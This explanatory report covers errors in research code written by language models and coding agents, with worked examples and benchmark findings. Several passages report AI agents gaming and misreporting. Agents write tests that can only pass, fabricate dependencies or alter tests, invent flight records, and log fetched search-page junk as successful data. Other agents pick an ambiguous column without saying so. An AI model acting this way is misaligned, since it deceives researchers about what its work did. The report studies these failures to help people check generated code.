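# Reliability of LLM-generated code in research: bugs, security flaws and the difficulty of reviewing long programs

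## What can go wrong when a language model writes research code?

Research code is software that scientists write for their own work, such as scripts that clean a data set, simulations of a climate or a protein, and programs that fit a statistical model. Analysis code is research code that turns data into a study's numbers, tables and figures. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can now write research code from a description in ordinary English. Generated code is code that a language model has written, wholly or mostly, at a person's request.

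A generated program can stop with an error message, which at least alerts the user. In research the bigger worry is a silent error, which lets the program finish normally but makes its output wrong. Scientists made silent errors long before language models existed, and some reached famous papers. But researchers can now obtain far more code than before without writing or even reading any of it.

### How researchers get code from a model

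In completion, the simplest method, the model proposes the next line or few lines as the researcher types in their editor. GitHub Copilot is the best-known example. In a chat, the researcher describes a task to ChatGPT or a similar product, usually in a browser, and copies the code it returns. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, expected code from chat to be harder to check. Completion tools give shorter answers on average and suit code that the programmer has already planned, whereas people may turn to chat when they do not know how to write the code at all.

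A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a language model that reads files, writes code, runs it and revises it over many steps with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), an agent can start from a research idea and a data set, write and run an analysis, interpret the output and repeat the cycle on its own.

In mid-2025, most scientists who used AI for programming mainly used general chat products. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) questioned 868 researchers who program, nearly all in the United States. Of the 609 who named a main AI tool, 77.5% named a general chat product and 14.4% a dedicated programming tool. Coding agents have spread quickly since. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 20% of the 1,260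 quantitative social scientists it surveyed in February and March 2026 used a coding agent more than once a week. By October, that share had reached 40%. Anthropic sells a coding agent and gave 400 researchers in the study access to it, so the rise among social scientists at large may well be smaller.

The amount of code per request has grown too. In *Vibe coding for science*, Jones (2026) interviewed scientists for *Nature*, including the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather, who gives a tool several pages of requirements and gets back thousands of lines of code. The chemist Jesse Meyer had a model build a whole pipeline (a chain of programs, each working on the previous one's output) for data on proteins and other biological molecules. It took four prompts, less than ten minutes and under $2, while professional programmers might have needed months or years without AI. Meyer presented the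 pipeline as a demonstration and advised against using such code for anything important without substantial checks. This way of working is called "vibe coding", which in its purest form means that the user looks only at the product and never at the code.

### Three meanings of "it works"

A researcher who says a generated program works may mean that it runs, passes its tests, or gives the right answer.

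A program runs if it finishes without an error message. That rules out misspelled commands, missing files and calls to functions that do not exist, but few other mistakes.

A test is a program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Passing shows that the code behaves as expected on the inputs tested, if the expected values are correct. A code change can therefore pass the available tests but fail stronger ones, which is called a plausible-but-wrong patch. Meyer told Jones that AI tools sometimes write tests for their own code that can only pass, which makes those tests worthless.

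A program can run without errors and still produce output that doesn't follow from the data and the stated method. Richard Morey, a psychologist at Cardiff University, asked an AI tool for an interactive graph showing how the sensitivity of an experiment depends on its sample size. He specified a t-test, a standard method for judging whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. The program ran and its labels read "t-test", but Morey found that the code used a z-test, a simpler method that treats the spread of the data as known instead of estimating it. The two methods nearly agree for large samples, but the z-test is inaccurate for small ones, so a test of the program on a sample of several hundred would probably have missed the error.

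The correct output is hard to establish for any software, and harder for research code. A programmer who builds an online shop knows what the total of a basket should be, but a researcher runs an analysis because nobody yet knows the result. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) point out in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* that scientists often program to explore data or to simulate systems they cannot observe directly, so they don't know what the correct output should look like.

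The shop's code also runs thousands of times a day, and customers complain when it overcharges them, whereas an analysis script may run only once, for one paper. In O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 survey, nearly 80% of researchers published their code at least sometimes, but only 9.5% said that scientists outside their group reused it most of the time or always. Few outsiders therefore have a chance to notice a mistake.

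Formal testing is uncommon as well. Of the 868 respondents, 191 were unfamiliar with all four of the standard practices in the survey: version control (software that keeps every past state of the code), testing, code review and continuous integration (running the tests automatically after each change). Lack of training is part of the reason, since O'Brien cites estimates that around half of scientists who program have never had formal instruction in it. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) reports that many widely used research tools began as code accompanying a paper, written by small teams with little engineering experience or time for testing.

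These habits carry over to generated code. The 2025 survey also asked researchers how they had judged the result of one task they had given an AI tool. In the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code and 19.4% reading it. Only 2.8% mentioned a set of tests, and 2.0% a check by another person. Researchers may have forgotten to mention some checks, and most of the accounts come from users of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, before agents were common. Some researchers also relied on checks that a software engineer would not call testing, such as inspecting a plot (16.2%) or drawing on their knowledge of the field (11.1%). An expert who inspects a plot can catch an absurd result, but would not have caught Morey's z-test that way.

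### Test oracles, code review and pull requests

A test oracle is anything a tester can use to determine the right output, such as a hand calculation, an equation with a known exact solution, or an older program that people have reason to trust. Research code often has no oracle for the full calculation, but it may have one for part of it. For example, a researcher can invent data with an effect of known size and check whether the program recovers it. Of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed, 7.5% described comparing the output with an earlier or known result. Without an oracle, a test can still show that the output matches that of an earlier run, but both outputs may be wrong.

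Code review means that someone other than the author reads the code before anyone relies on it. A reviewer can find mistakes without knowing the right answer, for instance by noticing that the code runs a z-test where the paper describes a t-test. Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer, human or machine, finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who flagged every line would have perfect recall but be useless. Software companies review code routinely. Among the researchers behind the 506 accounts, 33.6% did so regularly, and journal referees rarely see a paper's code. People also miss more in a long program than in a short one.

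A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins a project. A programmer or coding agent makes the changes in a separate copy of the project. A website such as GitHub then shows the differences line by line and can run the project's tests, and someone with authority over the project accepts the changes, asks for corrections or rejects them. People who study coding agents often count pull requests because each one leaves a public record of that decision. But acceptance rates are weak evidence about code that a lone researcher copies from a chat window and runs without opening a pull request.

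### Errors in research code before language models

Generated code replaces code that was itself often faulty, so the human record is the fair standard of comparison. The most alarming number in that record is an estimate. Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, calculated how many errors should affect the output of one run of a program:

errors per run = L × x × b × m × p

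L is the number of lines of code, x the share of those lines that run, b the number of errors per line, m the chance that an error meaningfully changes the result, and p the chance that the wrong result still looks plausible to the scientist. For a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis, Soergel assumed 100,000 lines, 20% of them executed, 10 errors per 1,000 lines, and 10% for both m and p. The product is 2, and he concluded that a wrong output was "effectively 100%" likely. For a carefully tested 1,000-line program with 1 error per 1,000 lines, he estimated a 5% chance.

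Soergel's percentages estimate how often hypothetical programs produce wrong outputs. He examined no real programs and called his inputs "rank speculation". The first conclusion is also slightly too strong, because an average of two errors per run leaves some runs with none. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 86%. That chance depends heavily on the program's length. Soergel's table gives 1,000 to 10,000 lines as the code that supports a typical bioinformatics study, and at 10,000 lines, with his other guesses unchanged, the chance falls to about 18%. The formula is still useful for thinking about generated code. If a model makes as many errors per line as a person but writes ten times as many lines for the same task, its user has ten times as many errors to find, provided the run executes the same share of the lines.

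The best-known single case is a spreadsheet error by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. In 2010 they reported that growth is much lower in countries with very high public debt, and politicians cited the finding in support of spending cuts. One of their formulas for an average had left out five countries. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, the economists who exposed the error, also objected to data that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded and to the way they had weighted countries. Those choices also affected the result, so the claim in *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) that the formula error inverted the conclusion is overstated.

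A coding mistake alone reversed the findings of a clinical trial. In 2018 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study reporting that a support programme for patients in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, reduced later hospital visits. While preparing the data, the team had recoded the two groups from "1, 2" to "0, 1" and accidentally swapped them. The *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019) explains that the analyst ran some test analyses, but the output showed only a variable named "arm", with no label for which group was which, so it didn't reveal the swap. With the groups corrected, patients in the programme had more hospital and emergency visits for their disease over six months than those under usual care, 1.4 against 0.7, as NEJM Journal Watch reported.

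The trial's researchers found that error and reported it themselves. Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted* (2024) describes researchers who did the same with a vaping study, which another *JAMA* journal withdrew two months after publication, citing "significant coding errors" among other problems. The number of retractions therefore depends on candour and luck as well as on the number of mistakes.

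*Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) reports a systematic check of the code for 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, all in leading journals that require authors to share data and code. People must have written nearly all of that code, given how long such papers take. About 25% of the studies had at least one coding error (26% in economics and 16% in political science), not counting minor problems such as missing software packages and broken file paths. Some errors were serious, such as large-scale duplication of observations or wrong labels on the main treatment variable, but others did not affect the studies' conclusions.

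The true share of studies with errors is probably higher. Only about 30% of the articles came with the raw data and the code that cleaned it, so a mistake like the swapped groups in the lung trial would often have been invisible. The journals also had unusually strict rules. Over 85% of the published results could be regenerated from the authors' files, but Brodeur's team warns that a result may be regenerated perfectly and still rest on a coding error. In 23 cases, team members rewrote an analysis in different statistical software and found major differences from the original in three and minor ones in ten.

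### How a generated program can fail its user

The most direct failure is a wrong result. Researchers told Jones that generated code may fill in missing data with made-up values so that a calculation can finish, or smooth a graph until it looks as expected. In both cases, the user gets a finished figure without any warning that this has happened.

A program can also compute everything correctly but contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the program do what its owner did not permit. Vulnerabilities mattered little in a script that ran on only one laptop. But Hausfather now builds and hosts websites in a day with AI tools, and a website takes requests from strangers. If a hospital researcher did the same with patient records, the site could show accurate charts and also let visitors download the records.

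Finally, a program can produce a result that nobody can regenerate. Researchers can easily lose provenance, the record of which data, code and run produced a reported number, when a model rewrites a script many times in an afternoon and they keep only the last version. A fault in the code can also make a result impossible to regenerate. Samsonau describes a published speech-synthesis program with a setting for the random seed, the starting number that should make a random process repeatable. The program accepted the setting but never used it, so a second run with the same seed would divide the data differently, with no indication of why the results had changed. Meyer expects that researchers may one day publish their prompts instead of their code. With current models, the prompts would not be enough to regenerate a result, because the same prompt can produce a different program the next time.

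## Which errors change a result without stopping the program?

Most silent errors in analysis code are valid operations applied to the wrong data or the wrong question. A program that averages the wrong column breaks no rule of the programming language, so it produces no error message. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data analysis agent running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had scored zero on a benchmark task. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem, even though it repeatedly checks its own plan. About 42% of these silent errors came from selecting the wrong data, and about 30% from transforming the data wrongly.

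### Joins that duplicate or drop rows

A join combines two tables by matching values in a shared column, such as a patient number. If a patient appears once in the first table and twice in the second, the joined table contains that patient twice. Joins are supposed to work this way, and a researcher who wants a list of visits needs both rows.

Suppose a trial has 50 treated and 50 control patients, and 25 recover in each arm. One table has a row for each patient, with the arm and the outcome. Another has a row for each visit. Ten of the treated patients who recovered have two visit records, and everyone else has one. A researcher asks for recovery rates from the combined data, and the model writes two lines using pandas, the most common Python library for tables:

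```
data = patients.merge(visits, on="patient_id")
data.groupby("arm")["recovered"].mean()
```

The second line averages over rows, and the rows are now visits instead of patients.

| Arm | Patients | Recovered | True rate | Rows after the join | Rows marked recovered | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 50 | 25 | 50% | 60 | 35 | 58.3% |
| Control | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

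The treatment made no difference, but the output shows a benefit of 8.3 percentage points. Both lines of code read naturally, and 58.3% is an unremarkable recovery rate. The same error could have made the treatment look harmful. If ten patients who did not recover had come back instead, the recovery rate in the treated arm would have been 25 of 60, or 41.7%.

Checking that the table still has 100 rows catches the mistake, because it now has 110. Counting the distinct patients as well is safer, because this kind of join by default drops any patient who is missing from either table. If ten control patients had no visit record, the join would add ten rows and remove ten, leaving 100 rows but only 90 patients.

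Yan and colleagues found both kinds of faulty join in agents' work. One agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it merged them without specifying how to match the entries. This produced a tidy table of all 25 combinations. In another task, a join ran successfully but lost a year of data.

### Wrong filters and cohort boundaries

A filter decides which rows enter the analysis, so a wrong filter changes who is studied. Suppose a researcher wants all patients admitted up to 31 December 2023, and the code keeps admission times up to "2023-12-31". Pandas treats that date as midnight at the start of the day, so the filter drops nearly everyone admitted on the 31st. A study of the whole year would barely change, but a study of New Year's Eve injuries would lose most of its cases. The condition looks right because it contains the requested date. Testing it on one invented patient,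 admitted at 3 p.m. on the 31st, would expose the problem.

Filters also fail when their spelling doesn't match the data. Yan and colleagues describe a filter for "United States" on a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". It returns no rows, which a user may notice. A column that contains both spellings is more dangerous, because the filter keeps only part of the American data and the output looks normal. Researchers can avoid this by listing every distinct value in the column before filtering.

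### Missing values and units

Mishandling missing values can change a result without stopping the program. For example, ten patients are asked to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Eight answer, with an average of 5, and two leave the question blank. If the code replaces the blanks with zeros, the average falls to 4. Zero is a valid pain score, so nothing in the cleaned table looks odd. If the treated arm has more blanks than the control arm, the treatment will appear to relieve pain. Many data sets use a code such as 999 for a missing answer, and a program that treats it as a number will inflate the average. Comparing the number of blanks, the number of zeros and the largest values before and after cleaning reveals both mistakes.

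Unit errors are easy to see if the units differ greatly. Laboratories report blood glucose in either millimoles per litre or milligrams per decilitre, and the second number is about 18 times the first. A graph of mixed data therefore shows two separate clumps. Pounds and kilograms are harder to tell apart, because a weight of 90 is plausible in either. In most programming languages the sine function takes angles in radians, so a program that enters 30 degrees as "30" gets −0.99 instead of 0.5. Every sine lies between −1 and 1, so checking the range of the output would not reveal the error, but working out a single value by hand would.

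### A statistical method that does not fit the study

Morey's z-test, labelled as a t-test, used the wrong formula. A program can also apply the right formula to data that break its assumptions. For example, an experiment might measure 100 cells from each of five treated and five untreated mice. An ordinary t-test on all the cells treats them as 1,000 independent observations, but if cells from the same mouse are nearly alike, there are only about ten. The estimated difference between the groups may be correct, but its margin of error will be about ten times too small, so chance variation between mice can look like a strong effect.

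Statistical programs usually print the degrees of freedom, a number tied to the sample size, next to the result. For this experiment it should be 8, and a value of 998 means the test counted cells instead of mice. A reader who looks only at the effect size and its significance will miss the error.

Smaller mismatches come from competing definitions. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes generated code that computed a standard deviation by dividing by the number of values, n, where the exercise required n − 1. This makes the result about 11% too low with five measurements, but only 0.5% too low with 100. Whether the model was at fault is debatable, because the exercise asked only to "calculate the standard deviation", and dividing by n is correct when the data cover a whole population. Python libraries also use different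 defaults. NumPy divides by n and pandas by n − 1.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the evaluation data reaches the model or analysis being tested. Scientists who build a model to predict which patients have cancer, for example, need to test it on patients whose data they did not use to build it. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation. They divide the samples into several parts, called folds, build the model on all folds but one, and test it on the fold left out. They repeat this until they have tested on every fold, then combine the errors.

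Using all the samples to choose predictors before cross-validation can make a classifier look far more accurate than it is. A well-known textbook simulation shows this with 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 predictors, which are random numbers unrelated to the classes. No method can do better than guessing, so the true error rate is 50%. The faulty analysis first picks the 100 predictors that correlate best with the class labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validates a simple classifier that uses only those 100. Over 50 repetitions of the simulation, the average estimated error was 3%.

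The mistake is in the selection step. Among 5,000 meaningless predictors, the best 100 will have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more with the labels of 50 samples by luck alone. Because the selection used every sample, that luck extends to the samples later held out for testing. In a random set of ten samples, the chosen predictors still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels, when it should have been about zero. The correct order is:

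1. Divide the samples into folds at random.
2. Leave one fold out, and select the best predictors using only the other folds.
3. Build the classifier from those predictors, again using only the other folds.
4. Predict the classes in the fold left out, and record the errors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every fold, selecting the predictors afresh each time, and combine the errors.

With this procedure the estimated error would be about 50%. Predictors can be selected before the split if the selection ignores the labels, for example by keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most.

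The faulty version is easy to miss in review because the code does include a cross-validation step. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* warn of the same mistake in a realistic example, where a researcher uses all 200 people to pick the 20 most significant of 1,000 genes and only then cross-validates. A good test is to shuffle the labels at random and rerun the entire analysis. If the estimated error is still far below 50% for two equal classes, information is leaking.

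Programs often rescale each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Samsonau gives an example of faulty code that computes both from the training and test data together. Correct code computes them from the training data alone and applies them unchanged to the test data. This leak usually distorts the result much less than selecting predictors on all the data, because the average and standard deviation are computed without the labels.

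Leakage was common long before agents wrote analyses. Samsonau cites work from 2023 in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan documented leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields.

### Unset random seeds

Without a fixed random seed, a program that randomly divides data into training and test sets will divide it differently on each run. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and the test set has 100 cases, its measured accuracy will typically vary by about four percentage points from one random test set to another. A single run produces one precise-looking figure, which doesn't show this variation. A user who reruns the script while fixing other things may stop when the figure happens to be unusually high.

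Running the program twice reveals a missing random seed, but setting a seed may only preserve a split of the data that happens to give a good result. Running the analysis with ten or twenty different seeds and reporting the spread of results is more informative.

### Error handlers that hide a failure

An error handler is code that runs when another piece of code fails. A model that has to write a program for rainfall data might produce this:

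```
try:
    rainfall = read_station("station_12.csv")
except Exception:
    rainfall = 0
```

If the file is missing or damaged, the error handler records zero rainfall for that station and the program continues. Such a handler can be good practice on a website, where one broken component shouldn't stop the whole page from working. In an analysis, it makes missing data look like a drought. A researcher can check for such handlers by renaming an input file and running the program, which should then stop.

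An agent can also improvise a substitute for missing data while it works. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a run in which an agent using GPT-5 had to analyse a data file, but the file's web address returned a "not found" error. The agent looked for a cached copy and received a Google search page instead. It read the page's source code as a table of 18 rows and one column, logged that it had fetched the data successfully, saved the table as a data file and analysed it. Opening the saved file would have exposed the error.

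Invented data can be harder to recognise. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) reports a conversation with a flight-search agent in which the search, which should have supplied 74 records, never ran. When the user asked for flights under 30,000 points, the model made up two, with plausible airlines and round prices. When the user raised the limit to 87,499 points, it made up three more to fill the wider range. Another design of the same system returned an empty table, so the user could at least see that something was wrong. This is a single conversation and not a research task, but an agent that fills a table for a study could fail in the same way. Tracing a few rows back to their source would reveal the invented data.

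Error handling can disable the checks that should catch other errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system whose summary counted only checks that had failed, so it reported no problems when checks had crashed. In the same system, 67 checks did nothing for months because the program looked for their code in the wrong place and instead ran an empty string, which always passes. The fault was discovered only when a deliberately planted error did not trigger a new check.

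### Why models produce these errors

Experiments support two explanations: models fill gaps in a request with unstated assumptions, and they often lack information about the data set. A third explanation, that training pushes models toward code that merely runs and passes checks, is plausible but largely conjecture.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of gaps directly by making the goal ambiguous in 51 prediction tasks. One task originally asked the agent to predict the column "count" in bicycle rental data. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added an equally plausible decoy called "val_2", and asked the agent to "predict value". Across the five agents tested, the share of tasks in which the agent predicted the wrong column ranged from 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4).

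Choosing at random between two columns would be wrong half the time, so we can infer little about the agents' judgement from these rates. The bigger worry is that the agents almost never mentioned making a choice. At most 4% of final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that let the user correct it, even when the agent's working notes acknowledged it. When agents could ask one question and were guaranteed a truthful answer, they used the wrong column in only 2% to 24% of tasks, so missing information caused most of the errors.

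However, agents did not reliably recognise when to ask. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and in none of the clear ones. But GPT-5.4, given the same instructions, never asked on a separate set of tasks from which the researchers had removed the measure of success. The researchers created the gaps in the tasks on purpose, so the study can't show how often real requests contain them.

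Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with much older models, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, on short programming exercises. They guessed why each program had failed, changed that part of the request and let the model try again. They attributed 56% of the mistakes to misleading wording and 21% to poor examples in the request. One exercise asked whether two words "have the same characters". The model compared how often each letter occurred, but the exercise concerned only which letters occurred. After they reworded this to "the same set of unique characters", the new code passed. These percentages may overstate the role of wording, since the second attempt might have succeeded for other reasons.

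Even a clear request leaves out much of what a researcher knows about the data, such as which spelling a column uses or which patients have several records. *SilentProbe* (2026) measured the consequences for agents that query online data services. In 94 of 192 complete runs, the agent ended up with no matching rows. In 41% of these cases it wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it gave a figure that had not come from the data. Most answers included some caution. The agents tried another search term in only 11 cases, guessing at vocabulary the service had never shown them (for instance, replacing "information security" with "security" or "infosec"). None of these attempts recovered any data.

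Yan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that such knowledge matters. Their agent system, which inspects the files before the analysis begins, made 289 silent errors on 1,054 tasks. When they removed the inspection and gave the agent only basic information about the files, it made 409.

Developers often train models to write code by rewarding programs that run and pass tests. A program that stops because a file is missing would get no reward, whereas one that substitutes a default value might pass. A model trained this way could learn to keep programs running even when something has gone wrong. The rainfall handler and the search page saved as data both fit this explanation, but a model could also have copied these habits from ordinary web software. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) deliberately gives agents a reason to cheat by using tests that need a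 package the agent cannot obtain. The tests can pass only if the agent fabricates a replacement or alters them. Such an experiment can measure how often agents cheat, but showing that these rewards are the cause would require comparing models that differ only in how developers rewarded them.

Models may also have learned errors from the code in their training data. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 studies and names faulty public code as one source of bugs. If published analyses often leak data, a model trained on them may well reproduce the leak, though this too is an inference. Chen and colleagues attributed only about 6% of mistakes to wrong knowledge from training. In one of these, the model wrote Python code to split a text into sentences but used a pattern that works in Java. Python searched for the pattern as literal text, did not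 find it and treated the whole passage as one sentence. The program finished normally with the wrong count.

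## How often is generated software wrong, and compared with what?

Most measurements of errors in generated code come from general software, because public projects keep open records of their tests, reviews and corrections. Scripts written for a single study rarely have such records. The measurements vary widely. On one popular benchmark, different second checks rejected from 1% to about half of the AI patches (small changes to existing code) that had already passed the benchmark's own tests. Many studies also don't report how human code does under the same check, so their error rates can't be compared with a human rate.

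### Programs that crash or do not compile

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, sorted 86,726 failing programs by cause of failure. Seven models had written them in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve programming-contest problems. Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, rejected 52,669 of the programs for breaking the language's rules. The other 34,057 failed while running.

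The study covers only failures, so it shows which errors are common among them but gives no overall error rate. It also leaves out silent errors, because they are harder to classify reliably.

Many of the failures were elementary. In C++, 56.6% of compilation errors came from using a library function without loading the library, compared with 8.1% in Java, which loads its basic functions automatically. In Java and Rust, the most common error was a type mismatch, such as combining two kinds of number that the language treats as different types (about 43% in each). GPT-4.1-mini classified the errors, and its labels exactly matched human labels in 81% to 91% of the examples checked, depending on the language and kind of error.

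These frequencies are already largely out of date. Four of the seven models are small open models from 2024. One of them, Qwen2.5 14B, made 2,486 compilation errors, 1,331 of them due to missing libraries. On the same C++ problems, the newer gpt-oss-120b made 102, only one of them due to a missing library. A coding agent that compiles its own code can also detect such errors immediately.

However, feedback rarely led to a correct program. After the researchers showed the models their error messages, at most 15.4% of cases of each main type of compilation error ended with a program that passed every test. The study also excludes Python, a common language for research code. Python reports an undefined variable only when the program reaches that line, so the mistake can go unnoticed in code that a given data set never triggers.

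### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. The patch counts as a solution if it passes a set of hidden tests. The project's own programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can miss faults in a different one.

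In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the lines of code that each fix affects. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184, nearly one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

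In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to send a database password to another program in a way that accepts only text. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed even though they left out the step that converts other passwords to text. A new test with a non-text password exposed the fault. An analysis script tested only on complete, tidy records has the same kind of gap.

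The errors in these patches look different from those that stop a program. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic, 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others, and only seven to mismatched types.

Stricter tests can also reject good patches. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the human fix, and they corrected those tests. With those tasks excluded, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total. Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is the share of tasks with problematic tests. The share of valid patches that the tests wrongly reject could be higher or lower.

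Other checks give very different rates. An earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. Wu and colleagues also discuss PatchDiff, an audit of 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all of the projects' own tests, rather than the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 faulty patches (8%). Comparing each patch with the human fix on newly generated inputs found different behaviour in 260 (30%), though a difference may be harmless. The auditors inspected 77 of these 260 and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51. With so many cases undecided, "one in five" is better read as the result of one demanding set of tests than as a fixed property of AI patches.

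SWE-ABS also cannot show whether people would do better. Its method checks new tests against the human fix, so that fix cannot fail them. Human patches can have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which novice programmers wrote patches that passed the tests they could see but failed independent ones.

Researchers who use generated code often have no hidden tests, and may let software write the tests as well. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks with two older models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 patches that passed automatically generated tests, but 50 of them failed the hidden evaluation. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. The models then revised their patches using the same generated tests, but most of the apparent improvement was false. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained eight patches that passed the hidden evaluation and 14 that passed only the generated tests,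 while GPT-4o gained nine and 13.

### What reviewers object to

The fairest comparison with people comes from *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, judged 296 AI patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also judged 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier, and they were not told which patches came from people.

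The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to avoid blaming AI for every rejection of an AI patch. A model whose patches the maintainers would accept on 34% of tasks therefore scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the benchmark, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

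A rejected patch is not necessarily wrong. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were just wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus's patches were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Correctness can therefore improve without much change in the acceptance rate. A researcher could get the right number from a patch that a maintainer would send back for its style, although untidy code is harder to check.

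The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after comments. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would exaggerate the gap. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, and the newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025.

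CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review tools, compared 320 pull requests co-authored by AI with 150 that it assumed were written only by humans. According to CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), the AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the human group's 6.45. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

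CodeRabbit's interest in the result is not the only reason to treat the 1.7 figure with caution. The company inferred authorship from signals such as commit messages, and assumed that pull requests without any such signals were human-written. If some of that "human" code was generated, the true gap could be larger. But CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request instead of per line, so longer AI pull requests would contain more issues even if their code were just as good. An "issue" can also be a matter of formatting, but Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, which CodeRabbit sponsored, presents the finding as "1.7 times as many bugs". The article also contradicts the report on error handling. The report finds gaps in error handling nearly twice as often in AI code, while the article describes AI code as almost twice as likely to include error-handling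 checks.

A better comparison would use similar code from the same projects. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) matched 19,816 AI-generated files with human files from the same project, in the same language and, where possible, differing in length by no more than 20%. They found the AI files through comments in which programmers named the tool they had used, so even this sample leaves out programmers who didn't mention it.

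### What happens to the code later

Badly made code should be harder for the next programmer to work on. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with AI-assisted code in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who had to develop them further without AI.

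The second group worked slightly faster on code from AI-assisted developers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores for CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is to maintain, also did not differ significantly overall, though they were significantly higher when habitual AI users had written the original code. The lead author works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, so this study has a commercial connection too. But its main measure was the time that new developers needed, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence about maintainability than CodeRabbit's comparison.

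The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Participants chose what to keep from the AI's suggestions, and none handed the whole task to an agent. The result therefore applies to developers working with an assistant and is weaker evidence about thousands of lines of generated code that nobody has read. Code that is easy to extend can also still produce wrong results.

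*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects, following each line until someone changed or deleted it or 2025 ended. When every pull request is given equal weight, later changes affected 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines. Within the same project, an agent's line was 17% less likely to change at any given time than a human one. The difference came mainly from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Lines by Devin, a more autonomous agent, changed about as often as human lines.

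The difference between agents and people was statistically significant when Rahman and colleagues weighted every pull request equally, but not when they weighted every line equally, which let a few huge pull requests dominate. They give the example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Changes have then affected 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

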